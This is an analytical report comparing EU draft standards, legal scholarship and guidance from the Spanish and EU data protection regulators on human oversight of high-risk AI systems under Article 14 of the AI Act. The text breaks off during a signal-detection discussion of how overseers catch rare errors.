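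None of the three headings is specifically for the most familiar form of oversight, in which a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The draft might cover it under one of them or in the general clause that introduces them. If not, the draft would differ noticeably from Canada's directive, where the main difference between levels is whether a person makes the final decision.

The headings run from the least demanding category to the most demanding, which would suit a scale that rises with risk. Whether a riskier system must use a more demanding category depends on the text of the clauses. The JRC's expectations allow either answer, because they concern how providers choose measures and do not dictate which ones they choose.

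### Measures left to the deployer

Clause 5.4 of the draft appears to restrict how much a provider can leave to the hospital, though Article 14(3) could be read as permission to leave nearly everything. The clause contains conditions for deployer-implemented measures, a subclause called "Limitations on residual risk", and specifications for notifications that the deployer sets up.

If the limitation works as its heading suggests, a provider could not sell a tool with a large remaining risk and rely on the hospital's staff to contain it. That would be one of the draft's most useful contributions, because the provider, unlike the night-shift doctor, can change the software. Its value would depend on how the provider measures the remaining risk and who sets the limit.

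### Automation bias, interpretation and the power to intervene

The draft seems to go further on automation bias than Article 14(4)(b), which covers only awareness. Clause 5.5 has one subclause on awareness and another on testing for the bias, which would presumably require evidence about how people behave when they use the system. An on-screen warning might satisfy the first subclause, but a provider could not learn from it whether doctors still follow wrong scores.

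Clause 5.6 covers training material and support for interpreting outputs for "designated persons", the draft's term for overseers. The division of labour is sensible because the provider knows what a score of 0.3 means and can explain it, while the deployer has to find time for staff to learn it.

Clause 5.7 gives separate subclauses to four functions through which an overseer can intervene. Article 14(4) names the first three without defining them. In ordinary usage, they differ as follows for the head-scan tool:

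| Function | What the overseer might do |
|---|---|
| Disregard | Leave the score out of account when reading the scan |
| Override | Replace the tool's result with her own diagnosis |
| Reverse | Undo something the tool has already done, such as moving a scan down the queue |
| Safe-state transition | Stop the tool so that scans return to the order in which they arrived |

Treating them separately helps reveal gaps that a single requirement for "human control" could hide. For example, a job-screening system may let a recruiter override a score before the rejection email goes out but give her no way to reverse the rejection afterwards. Article 14 also requires that an overseer be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case. That requirement has no heading of its own, though the clause's general part may cover it.

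### Remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification is the only use with its own clause in the draft, and the request expressly allows standards to address this category of high-risk system. The Act's two-person check is mainly organisational. The draft adds a technical measure, the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests software that withholds a match until people have reviewed it.

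Other headings in the clause cover the review process and its interface, the reviewers' independence and competency, and documentation. Independence needs some mechanism because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may agree with it. The clause comes closer than any other part of the draft to combining technical and organisational measures, since it has software enforce the procedure and sets rules for the people who carry it out. A similar clause for diagnostic imaging or recruitment would have to answer different questions. For imaging, one question is how quickly a missed bleed becomes dangerous, which radiologists are better placed to answer than a committee writing standards for all sectors.

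Judging by the headings, the main parts of the draft compare with Article 14 like this:

| Part of prEN 18229-3 | Related part of Article 14 | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios, reaction timeframe, selection, infeasibility | Paragraphs 2 and 3 | A process for choosing either kind |
| Overload and conflict, review of assignments | None explicit | Mainly organisational |
| Review, alerts and monitoring | Paragraphs 3 and 4(a) | Both |
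| Measures left to the deployer | Paragraph 3(b) | Either |
| Automation bias | Paragraph 4(b) | Both |
| Interpretation support and training material | Paragraph 4(c) | Technical support, and material for an organisational measure |
| Disregard, override, reverse, safe state | Paragraph 4(d) and (e) | Technical |
| Remote biometric identification | Paragraph 5 | Both |

The European Commission's review of the standards constrains their organisational parts. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission described the checklist it will use to assess the standards. One criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. A clause requiring the provider to supply training material meets this criterion, but one setting a minimum number of overseers per shift probably does not. The heading on reviewers'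 competency could also conflict with it.

The harmonised standard can therefore require a system that allows good oversight, but it has limited means of requiring the hospital to provide that oversight. This is a serious gap if technical and organisational measures depend on each other as closely as advocates of combining them argue. The instructions for use, which the draft also covers, are the main link between the two kinds of measures because Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow them.

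### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, matters for oversight because oversight has to deal with residual risk. It defines risk as the Act does. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft requires "objective criteria" for that judgement but, according to its scope, "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

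Two companies selling similar head-scan tools could therefore accept different levels of risk. One might accept one missed bleed in every 10,000 scans, while the other might accept one in every 2,000. Both could follow the process, and the second could conclude that it needs less oversight even though its tool is more dangerous. A provider's choice is limited because it must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. An authority might ask why a competitor can do five times better, but only if it knew about the competitor.

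There is a reasonable case for leaving the level open, because no single figure would suit both a CV sorter and a surgical robot, and a committee would probably take years to agree on one. But this means the European drafts scale oversight to risk mostly through procedure. That makes the first of the three claims harder to test, because the amount of oversight would depend on the provider's own estimate of the risk and the threshold it chose.

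The problem is greater for fundamental rights because there is no agreed unit for the harm of an unfair rejection or a wrongful identification, whereas engineers can count missed bleeds. An annex to prEN 18228 covers risk acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, which in a standard means it contains no requirements.

### The international documents

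The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting their own document on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). According to its catalogue entry, it covers the control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle, in every type of organisation. National bodies began a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 24 November 2025, and the German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026.

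This document has a wider audience than prEN 18229-3, which is mainly for providers. Its scope includes a hospital that wants advice on organising its overseers, so the document could help fill the gap that the European request leaves around Article 26. It cannot close that gap legally, because guidance alone gives no presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC 42105 extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. Controllability is narrower than oversight. A system is controllable if somebody can take control of it, and a working stop button is good evidence of that. Oversight also requires a person who notices that something is wrong, has the authority to press the button and does so in time. A provider that demonstrated controllability would therefore meet much of the draft's clause on intervention functions, but little of its clauses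 on overload and automation bias.

European committees may build on international standards only where these are compatible with the Act. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, as a possible basis for the Act's rules on quality management, and found it unsuitable. The standard and the Act had fundamentally different concepts of risk and different objectives. A company that holds an ISO certificate may therefore still have most of the work of complying with the Act to do.

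### What belongs in law and what in a standard

Ho-Dac and Martinez, two legal scholars at the Université d'Artois, argue that legislators should make the political choices about oversight and that standards should specify how to implement them. They draw an analogy with case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which reserves the essential rules of a subject for the legislature. In their view, because oversight protects fundamental rights, the law should determine whether a system needs it, what oversight means and how strict the duty is. A standard can then refine or strengthen the duty but must not weaken it.

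Ho-Dac and Martinez classify each duty in two ways. A duty is strong if the text uses the equivalent of "shall", medium for "should" and weak for "may". It is also strict if the rule applies as written, or variable if the company has to decide what it means in its own case. The two-person check for biometric matches is strong and strict, at least where no exception applies. The duty to take "commensurate" measures is strong but variable. They find that Articles 14 and 26 contain mostly strong duties but that many are variable, which could weaken them in practice. They would have preferred a default rule that a person must verify the decision wherever a high-risk system could harm someone's physical or mental integrity.

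This is a helpful way to read prEN 18229-3, since the standard is mainly meant to make variable duties more consistent. The two authors suggest several ways to do this. A standard could define human oversight, which the Act never does, in terms of a person's ability to understand a system, monitor it and intervene. The new draft has a section of terms on human oversight, so it may well include such a definition. They also propose criteria for an overseer's education, experience and aptitude, which are harder to reconcile with the Commission's checklist because it discourages competence requirements in standards.

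Another suggestion is to decide how much a person should intervene by comparing the harm of bad decisions with the benefit of good ones, weighted by how likely the person and the system are to make each. Suppose the system makes 30 wrong decisions in 1,000 and a person makes 50. If all mistakes are equally harmful and all correct decisions equally beneficial, the system should get more autonomy under this method. If the person's mistakes are mostly harmless delays and the system's are mostly wrongful rejections, the system may need less autonomy instead.

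The method shows why it is hard to separate questions for law from questions for standards. Someone has to decide how many delays count as much as one wrongful rejection, which looks like the kind of political choice that the two scholars reserve for legislators. They insist that a standard cannot balance competing fundamental rights, yet they suggest that the method could assess costs and benefits in terms of those rights. Under prEN 18228, the provider would set the acceptable level of risk, so in some cases neither the legislature nor the standards committee would make the choice.

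### Who writes the standards and who can read them

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, objects in *Bias baked in* (2025) to private bodies writing rules that have legal status, with companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google deeply involved. It found that independent experts and civil society were outnumbered and short of funds. In July 2025 the group took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

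The Commission's main defence is that the committee needs people who know how AI systems work, many of whom are in industry. It rejected the idea of applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would shut out the companies that build AI. It also cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

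That figure is hard to verify. The Commission has no official statistics on who the experts work for, and outsiders cannot check the survey because its results are on a platform that requires a login. "Independents" may include consultants, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence in a process that takes years, because a large company can more easily afford to keep sending someone to meetings. About 200 people registered for one of these, the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

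Civil society groups hold some leading roles in the committee. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and an association for small businesses chairs the working group on risk management. The EU pays ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, but this has to cover all their standardisation work, not just AI.

People affected by an AI system have an interest in reading the rules for its oversight, but a draft costs €105.20, which will deter many of them. In 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Commission interprets this as applying only to standards it has already cited in the Official Journal. It refuses access to earlier drafts and minutes on the ground that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of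 CEN and CENELEC.

Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, which the Commission presents as a safeguard. BSI's page links to the draft, so people can read it and comment without buying a copy. The page lists four comments, which is not much public scrutiny for a text that could shape oversight across the EU, though others may have arrived by email or through other countries.

The objection about expertise in fundamental rights is perhaps the most important one for human oversight. The request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather this expertise, and the Commission can point to participants such as Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, a children's rights group. The Commission's own review is supposed to catch what the committee misses. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they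 fitted together. But when the Ombudsman asked whether the Commission had the in-house expertise for the final review, the Commission cited expertise in AI and standardisation and did not mention fundamental rights.

Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if a standard proves inadequate, although it said in February that it had no plans to do so.

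In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission that important questions about transparency remained (letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's position on those documents is therefore an interpretation that a court could reject.

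The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo meaningful review before approval. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office published a news item on that request, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

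The decision largely supports the Commission on accountability, but the Commission's critics still have a good argument on openness. The decision came seven weeks after the German enquiry on prEN 18229-3 closed, but more openness could still help outsiders follow how the committee handles the comments it received. In handling them, the committee will decide how strict the clauses on overload, residual risk and automation bias will be.

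## Which technical and organisational measures regulators recommend

While the standards bodies finish their drafts, providers and deployers can get practical advice on oversight from regulators. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and proposes measures for each requirement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, starts from the ways oversight goes wrong. Both see a need for training and a usable interface, but they disagree on how often a person should check a decision and, to some extent, on who is responsible for a bad one.

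### Who the guides are for

AESIA's guideline, revised on 10 December 2025, addresses providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. It is one of 16 guides from Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and authorities worked together on the Act's requirements. The guides are not binding, but they may have influence outside Spain because, according to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, they will provide a basis for the European guides that a Commission working group is preparing.

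The guideline quickly became outdated. It cites the combined draft standard from before the committee gave human oversight its own part, and AESIA planned to revise the guideline once the Digital Omnibus became law. In June 2026, shortly before the Omnibus became law, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) said the revision was still to come.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published in September in the TechDispatch series, is for providers and deployers of any system that automates decisions about people, with or without AI. It expressly offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), published in May, turns much of this advice into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, but it is not a formal test of compliance.

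Dutch advice is more closely tied to a rule already in force. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a decision with only a token human check still counts as solely automated. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, helps organisations work out when a check is more than a token one. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

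### Twelve assumptions the EDPS rejects

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. Six of them concern the overseer directly:

- Automation does not influence her judgement.
- She has the authority to decide.
- She has the means to override the system.
- She knows what to do.
- She is able to do it when the moment comes.
- She has "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and considers the interests of everyone affected.

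Any one of these can fail while the others work. In one of AESIA's examples, a system proposes how much aid a public authority should give to families at risk of social exclusion, and an official approves or changes each amount. She might see the proposed amount before she opens the family's file, and then only check whether it looks plausible. Her manager might have discouraged changes. The screen might have no field for a different amount, or nobody might have explained which cases call for one. After 150 routine applications, she could easily miss an unusual one. If the office judges her by the number of files she closes, she may not review each one carefully.

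The EDPS attributes an overseer's intentions partly to the employer, because deadlines and targets shape what the overseer tries to achieve. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not mention overseers' motives. A standard can hardly require good intentions, but it could advise employers not to reward overseers for speed alone.

The other six assumptions concern the technology and how people work with it. Three are that a system will stay within the conditions its designers foresaw, that it will hand over control when a case is too unusual for it, and that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system. The other three are that a human and a machine do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a real case or a study. These examples show that the assumptions can fail, but not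 how often they do.

The EDPS concludes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should organise effective oversight as if the system decided alone. The aid official's signature would therefore not be enough by itself.

### An early way of sorting the measures

In 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, a group at Harvard University sorted the demands of draft Article 14(4) into three layers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* uses AI-HOKS, a system for identifying students in Helsinki who need extra support. The technical layer contains what engineers build. The socio-technical layer covers what teachers and other staff need to know and may do, and the governance layer covers rules, rights and powers. Two of the five demands come out like this:

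| Demand | Technical layer | Socio-technical layer | Governance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Label AI suggestions and explain them in simple language | Encourage teachers to question the system; agree who is accountable for decisions | Have the city explain how it considered other information |
| Ability to stop the system | Build the AI as a separate module, so that students can still see grades and courses | Train teachers to find the data elsewhere; give users a way to alert engineers | Give the overseer the independence and power to stop it |

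The row on stopping the system best shows the method's value. The draft Act required only a stop button or something similar, while the model also covered what teachers and students would do afterwards. Legislators later added that the system must halt "in a safe state".

Other parts are less practical. For interpreting outputs, the governance layer is mostly references to data protection law and academic arguments, which a school could not easily turn into tasks. Counterfactual explanations are also listed under governance, although engineers would have to build them. None of the layers includes the time a teacher needs to review a suggestion, so sorting measures into layers does not guarantee a complete set.

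### How the technical measures work

A confidence score is a number, usually a percentage, that expresses how certain a model is of its output. The EDPS recommends these scores because they help overseers judge which outputs to trust. They only help if they match how often the system is right, so about nine in ten aid amounts proposed with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. Unusual cases remain a problem because, as the EDPS points out, systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities. AESIA's oversight guideline does not call for confidence scores.

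Explanations give the overseer reasons for an output. Some methods estimate how much each input, such as income or family size, raised or lowered the result. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example that a family would have qualified if its income had been €200 lower. In its companion guide on transparency, AESIA recommends explaining the system's overall reasoning, its treatment of groups of similar cases, and each individual decision. The group comparison may be the most useful to the aid official, because it can show her that one family is getting far less than others like it, which she could not learn from a single file.

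AESIA also wants providers to choose the simplest model that does the job. For both of its examples, the aid system and a smart insulin pump, it would use decision trees and linear regression and rule out neural networks. It reasons that extra accuracy might not matter much in a use such as granting aid. That reasoning applies less well to insulin, where a more accurate dose protects the patient.

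An anomaly alert compares an input, an output or a measure of performance with an expected range, and notifies somebody when the value is outside that range. In AESIA's example, an alarm alerts a doctor that a patient's next insulin dose differs from the usual one although the blood values are similar. The doctor decides what to do about the dose, asks the patient about anything the system does not take into account, and reports the matter to the provider. AESIA's guide also recommends that providers set minimum values for measures such as accuracy, and that somebody retrain or stop the system if it falls below them.

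The EDPS suggests that an aid system alert a person when, for example, income records contradict what an applicant declared. An alert threshold that is too strict leaves real errors unflagged, while one that is too loose produces so many alerts that the official stops reading them.

Logs let people check what happened. AESIA's records guide suggests recording the time of each action, the user, the input, the model version, the output and any alerts. Its oversight guideline adds the most valuable entry for reviewing overseers' work, a record of both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. Reviewers can then see how often overseers disagree with the system and in which kinds of case, but not whether an official who agreed had read the file. The EDPS checklist also includes measuring overseers' average reaction time, which would show whether they typically approve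 within seconds.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that many systems favour automation over manual input, so a person who spots an error cannot override it quickly. Even when an override works, the effort of using it can discourage people. The EDPS mentions that overseers may have to explain why they rejected an output. For example, if an official can accept an amount proposed by the system with one click but must write a paragraph to change it, accepting it is easier.

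The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes a related problem in hiring. After an interview, an assessor feels that a candidate lacks leadership, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for it. She may start to doubt herself because an impression is harder to justify than a number. Asking assessors for a brief reason in a sample of cases where they accept the algorithm's output, as well as when they reject it, would make the burden of justification more even.

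For a safe stop, AESIA recommends being able to deactivate the whole system immediately, however autonomous it is, and refers to a business continuity plan for restoring the work the system supported. What counts as a safe stop depends on the use. Aid officials can go back to assessing families by hand, but an insulin pump that simply switched off could leave a patient without insulin.

### What the organisation has to provide

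AESIA groups most of its organisational advice under a "governance model". In this model, managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors share responsibility for the system, follow set procedures, reassess the risks regularly and train everyone who works with it. The EDPS pays much more attention to the operator's daily working conditions.

The EDPS says that overseers may need expert knowledge of the field to be effective, such as radiology for a tool that reads MRI scans. The checklist also includes keeping an up-to-date list of the skills each role needs. The EDPS relies on clear roles, ethics training and workplace culture to encourage fitting intentions, but it does not explain how an employer could recognise them in a candidate.

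Both regulators recommend training. The EDPS says overseers should learn how the system works, where it has failed before, how to respond to common failures and which tools they have for intervening. They should also know which errors matter most, such as blocking a legitimate payment at a bank or missing a tumour at a cancer clinic. AESIA adds a test of what people have learned. It pays particular attention to training when a new version arrives, because an update can make earlier training obsolete, as the checklist also notes.

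The EDPS asks for "appropriate and sufficient time" for review. Its checklist specifies that overseers should have a maximum workload per shift, do no other tasks while overseeing, and get "cool-down" periods if they handle high-stakes or distressing decisions. Neither document suggests a figure for the workload, which is understandable given how much tasks vary, but this means an employer can meet the checklist item with almost any limit.

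AESIA's guideline doesn't address workload. This is its most serious omission, because the guideline usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high. If an office received 3,000 aid applications a week and had two officials, each working 40 hours, they would have about a minute and a half for each application, and the office could still follow the guideline.

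Overseers need authority both on paper and in practice. Under the checklist, the overseer's task description states that she may override the system. She can also halt the entire process without risk of reprisal if she suspects a fault that affects many cases ("stop-the-line" authority). This protection matters because she is visibly responsible if she overrides a correct output, but can blame the system if she approves a wrong one. The EDPS observes that overseers may hesitate to override the system for fear that it will later prove right.

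For escalation, the EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker for disputes between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system with a high confidence score, with senior management as the last resort. AESIA's transparency guide includes a channel for deployers to report problems to the provider. An organisation needs both because a manager can settle an individual case but cannot repair the software.

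For important decisions, the EDPS also recommends a second overseer. This person can review the first overseer's decision, which suits cases with time for reflection, or judge the case separately without seeing that decision.

Periodic review covers the overseers as well as the system. The EDPS wants regular external audits that examine how uncritically people follow the outputs, whether they have enough time and whether the culture lets them object. The checklist adds occasionally testing how overseers decide without the system, rotating them between tasks to prevent habit, and analysing a sample of logs, for example 10 per cent.

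It also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, but reviewers would have to know how many of the overrides were correct to interpret it. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is paying attention, while a high rate could mean that overseers are alert or, as the checklist warns, that the system should not be in use.

### Which measures need each other

Neither regulator pairs technical measures with organisational ones systematically, but most of their recommendations fit together in pairs. Without the condition in the right-hand column, the technical measure achieves little or nothing:

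| Technical measure | Organisational condition it needs |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | Training in what the number means, and a rule for handling low scores |
| Explanation | Time to read it, and enough knowledge of the subject to doubt it |
| Anomaly alert | Someone on duty with a manageable number of alerts |
| Log | Someone who reviews it and can get problems fixed |
| Override | Permission to use it, and no penalty for doing so |
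| Safe stop | A person allowed to use it, and staff who can carry on without the system |

The dependence also runs the other way:

| Organisational measure | Technical condition it needs |
|---|---|
| Selection of qualified overseers | Access to the case data, so that they can apply their knowledge |
| Training | An interface that shows the scores, warnings and controls the training refers to |
| Workload limit | A queue that holds cases until someone has reviewed them |
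| Authority to overrule | A control that changes the outcome before it takes effect, or reverses it |
| Protection from penalty | A record of what the overseer could see when she decided |
| Escalation | A way to flag a case and suspend the decision |
| Periodic review | Logs of both the proposed and the final action |

These pairs support the claim that technical and organisational measures depend on each other, but only as a general rule. A stop button is useless unless someone is authorised to press it, whereas a workload limit helps even if a supervisor enforces it with a paper list. Some technical safeguards need nobody on duty. The EDPS recommends guardrails that keep a system from operating outside its intended function. A pump that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum would protect a patient while the doctor slept, although someone still has to choose the maximum.

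### Where the regulators disagree

Regulators disagree most about how many decisions a person should check. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a human in the loop validate each action, and the aid official in its example examines applications one by one. The EDPS considers this often impractical where volumes are high, such as in welfare distribution, and accepts that people may review a sample. It admits that any retrospective review involves a delay and that families outside the sample may never learn of a mistake.

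AESIA's approach protects more people in theory, but an official with a minute and a half per case may protect very few of them. An office that cannot hire more staff might do better to review every refusal properly and only a sample of the awards, since a wrongful refusal harms a family more than a wrongful award.

AESIA uses "human on the loop" for review after the system has acted, whereas the Commission's expert group used it for a person who watches the system and can step in. A provider and a deployer could therefore agree on the label but expect different software.

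AESIA and the EDPS also differ on responsibility. AESIA wants people who interact with a high-risk system to know that they bear final responsibility for a decision. Elsewhere, the same guideline places final responsibility on people at both the provider and the deployer, which could include managers who never see a case. The EDPS objects to using overseers as scapegoats and asks organisations to look for the root causes of a failure. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from Madeleine Elish, who compared a person blamed in this way to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Telling an official that she is responsible may make her more careful, but it is unfair if she has neither the time nor the authority to act on that responsibility.

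AESIA treats transparency as essential to oversight and does not discuss whether it could backfire. The EDPS also recommends explainable systems, but cites experiments in which explanations increased overreliance. The recommendation and the experiments are compatible if explanations help overseers in ordinary cases and falsely reassure them in unusual ones. The EDPS does not say how a designer could get the benefit without the harm.

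Regulators also differ on whether to test overseers with deliberate errors during live use. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode in which the system produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to test whether overseers notice. It restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The EDPS praises a technique from security screening that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments during live work and gives the screener immediate feedback.

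The EDPS checklist allows anomalies to be planted regularly only where they neither affect individuals nor impair the overseers' work. This condition seems right, because software can show that a weapon was fake as soon as the screener has responded, but a fake insulin dose might reach a patient. AESIA's restriction also has a drawback, because people who know they are being tested are likely to be more alert than during ordinary work.

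### How the measures change with risk

AESIA barely explains what "commensurate" means in Article 14(3). Its explanation of that provision covers only what providers and deployers must each do, and refers readers to the whole guideline for measures. AESIA leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer but recommends the same human-in-the-loop oversight for the aid system and the insulin pump, although their harms differ in kind and speed. Its one general principle, given without examples or levels, is that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the stricter the checks and governance around it should be.

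The EDPS rejects a single model of oversight and wants measures adapted to the context, the task and the risk. Under its checklist, processes should be more formal and robust where the risk to people's rights is high, and can be lighter where it is low. A few items depend on the stakes, such as two independent overseers for decisions with legal effects, but most do not. The checklist's two parts are divided by whether overseers have the power to intervene rather than by risk, and it does not indicate which items an institution with a low-risk system may omit.

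The EDPS gives the most concrete advice on scaling oversight to risk, recommending a sampling rate that rises for high-risk or low-confidence cases. The aid office might review 5 per cent of routine awards but every case in which the system's confidence falls below a set level. This method adjusts oversight case by case, whereas Canada's questionnaire and the EU's list of high-risk uses assign a level to a whole system.

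It also has the same weakness as confidence scores, since a family whose situation the system misreads with high confidence would end up in the routine group. The EDPS also asks for representative samples, so the office would still need to pick some high-confidence cases at random from different kinds of families.

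## Why theory favours proportionate and combined measures

Regulators recommend more oversight measures than most deployers could afford, so a deployer has to work out how much oversight is worth the money and which measures achieve little without others. Safety regulators have long had a rule for deciding when to stop spending on reducing risk. More recent research on what an overseer needs in order to prevent harm supports combining measures, though not quite in the way that advocates of "technical plus organisational" measures usually describe.

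### How much risk reduction is enough

In EU law, the principle of proportionality means a rule should go no further than its aim requires. Recital 26 of the AI Act, quoted in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this principle by fitting the type and content of the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. Article 14(3) likewise requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the risks.

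The argument for scaling oversight to risk is mostly that oversight resources are scarce. A doctor who spends an hour confirming harmless outputs has less time to check dangerous ones. A measure also takes about the same resources whether each error it prevents is trivial or grave, so it prevents more harm where errors are grave.

No practicable amount of oversight removes all risk, so the law needs a test for how much may remain. Article 9(5) of the Act requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". It adds that providers may want to consider their own appetite for risk, which could differ a good deal from society's.

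A common rule in safety engineering is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. A safeguard that costs €10,000 and prevents €7,300 of harm fails the ordinary comparison, but ALARP would probably require it because it costs only about a third more than the harm it prevents.

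*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act through this rule. ALARP divides risks into those that are unacceptable, those that are acceptable once a company has reduced them far enough, and those too small to require action. The article matches these to the Act's banned, high-risk and more lightly regulated uses. It suggests that a system that triages emergency patients might need real-time intervention or checks by several people, while periodic audits and an override option might be enough for résumé screening. These examples help explain what "commensurate" oversight means, but there is still no scale for matching oversight to risk.

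The wording of Article 9 doesn't fully support this interpretation. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and the final text says "in as far as technically feasible". Neither phrase mentions cost. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argued for a test of reasonableness, and Parliament proposed adding one to this paragraph of Article 9, but legislators left it out. A provider that skipped a feasible design change because of its price would be relying more on scholarship than on the text.

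Ebers (2024) objects instead that the Act is less proportionate than its "risk-based" label suggests, because it lacks a risk-benefit analysis and case-by-case classification. If he is right about benefits, the provider of a head-scan tool could not defend a few missed bleeds under the Act by pointing to the many that doctors would have missed without the tool.

Proportionality is also misleading if people treat risk as a single number. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, whereas a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair. Later review can therefore be enough when errors are reversible, but outputs that could cause irreversible harm need a check before they take effect.

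### Four things an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power means that she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
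- Epistemic access means that she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. Somebody who is exhausted, or whose work is so dull that her mind wanders, may lack it.
- Fitting intentions, a term the EDPS also uses, means that she wants to do her job properly.

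On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. This is the best theoretical reason to combine measures, because exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing another. For example, a radiologist who is certain that a score is wrong can't help a patient at the back of the queue if she can't change its order.

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer. Five are technical features: options to intervene, an adaptable system, an understandable system, interpretable inputs and outputs, and software that preselects outputs for review. All five support causal power or epistemic access, but none supports self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on things like training, motivation, job design and fatigue. A provider that relied on technical features alone would therefore leave two of the four conditions unsupported.

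The list rests on judgement rather than measurement, and Sterz and colleagues say that linking factors to conditions sometimes needs considerable empirical research. The list also has exceptions. For example, software that locks the screen after two hours of continuous review is a technical measure, but it would protect an overseer's self-control.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That has to be set in proportion to the risk. They also describe a single overseer, but in a hospital the person who understands the error may not be the one with authority to suspend the tool. A team might meet the conditions jointly, as long as the information reaches the person with authority in time.

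Article 14(4) covers the conditions unevenly. Points (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping the system, correspond to causal power and self-control, and points (a) and (c), on understanding the system and its output, correspond to epistemic access. Automation bias, covered in point (b), affects both epistemic access and self-control. Almost nothing in the paragraph corresponds to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also note a gap that is easier to fix, which is that Article 14(4) covers understanding the system's output but not its input. An overseer who doesn't know what data the system received may be unable to tell that the output is wrong.

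### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Epistemic access is the hardest condition to secure when a system is usually right. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

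Suppose a public office uses a system that decides 10,000 applications a year and gets 200 wrong. An overseer looks at each decision and judges how suspicious it looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Her decision threshold is how suspicious a decision must look before she intervenes.

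Sensitivity follows from two rates that an office could measure:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

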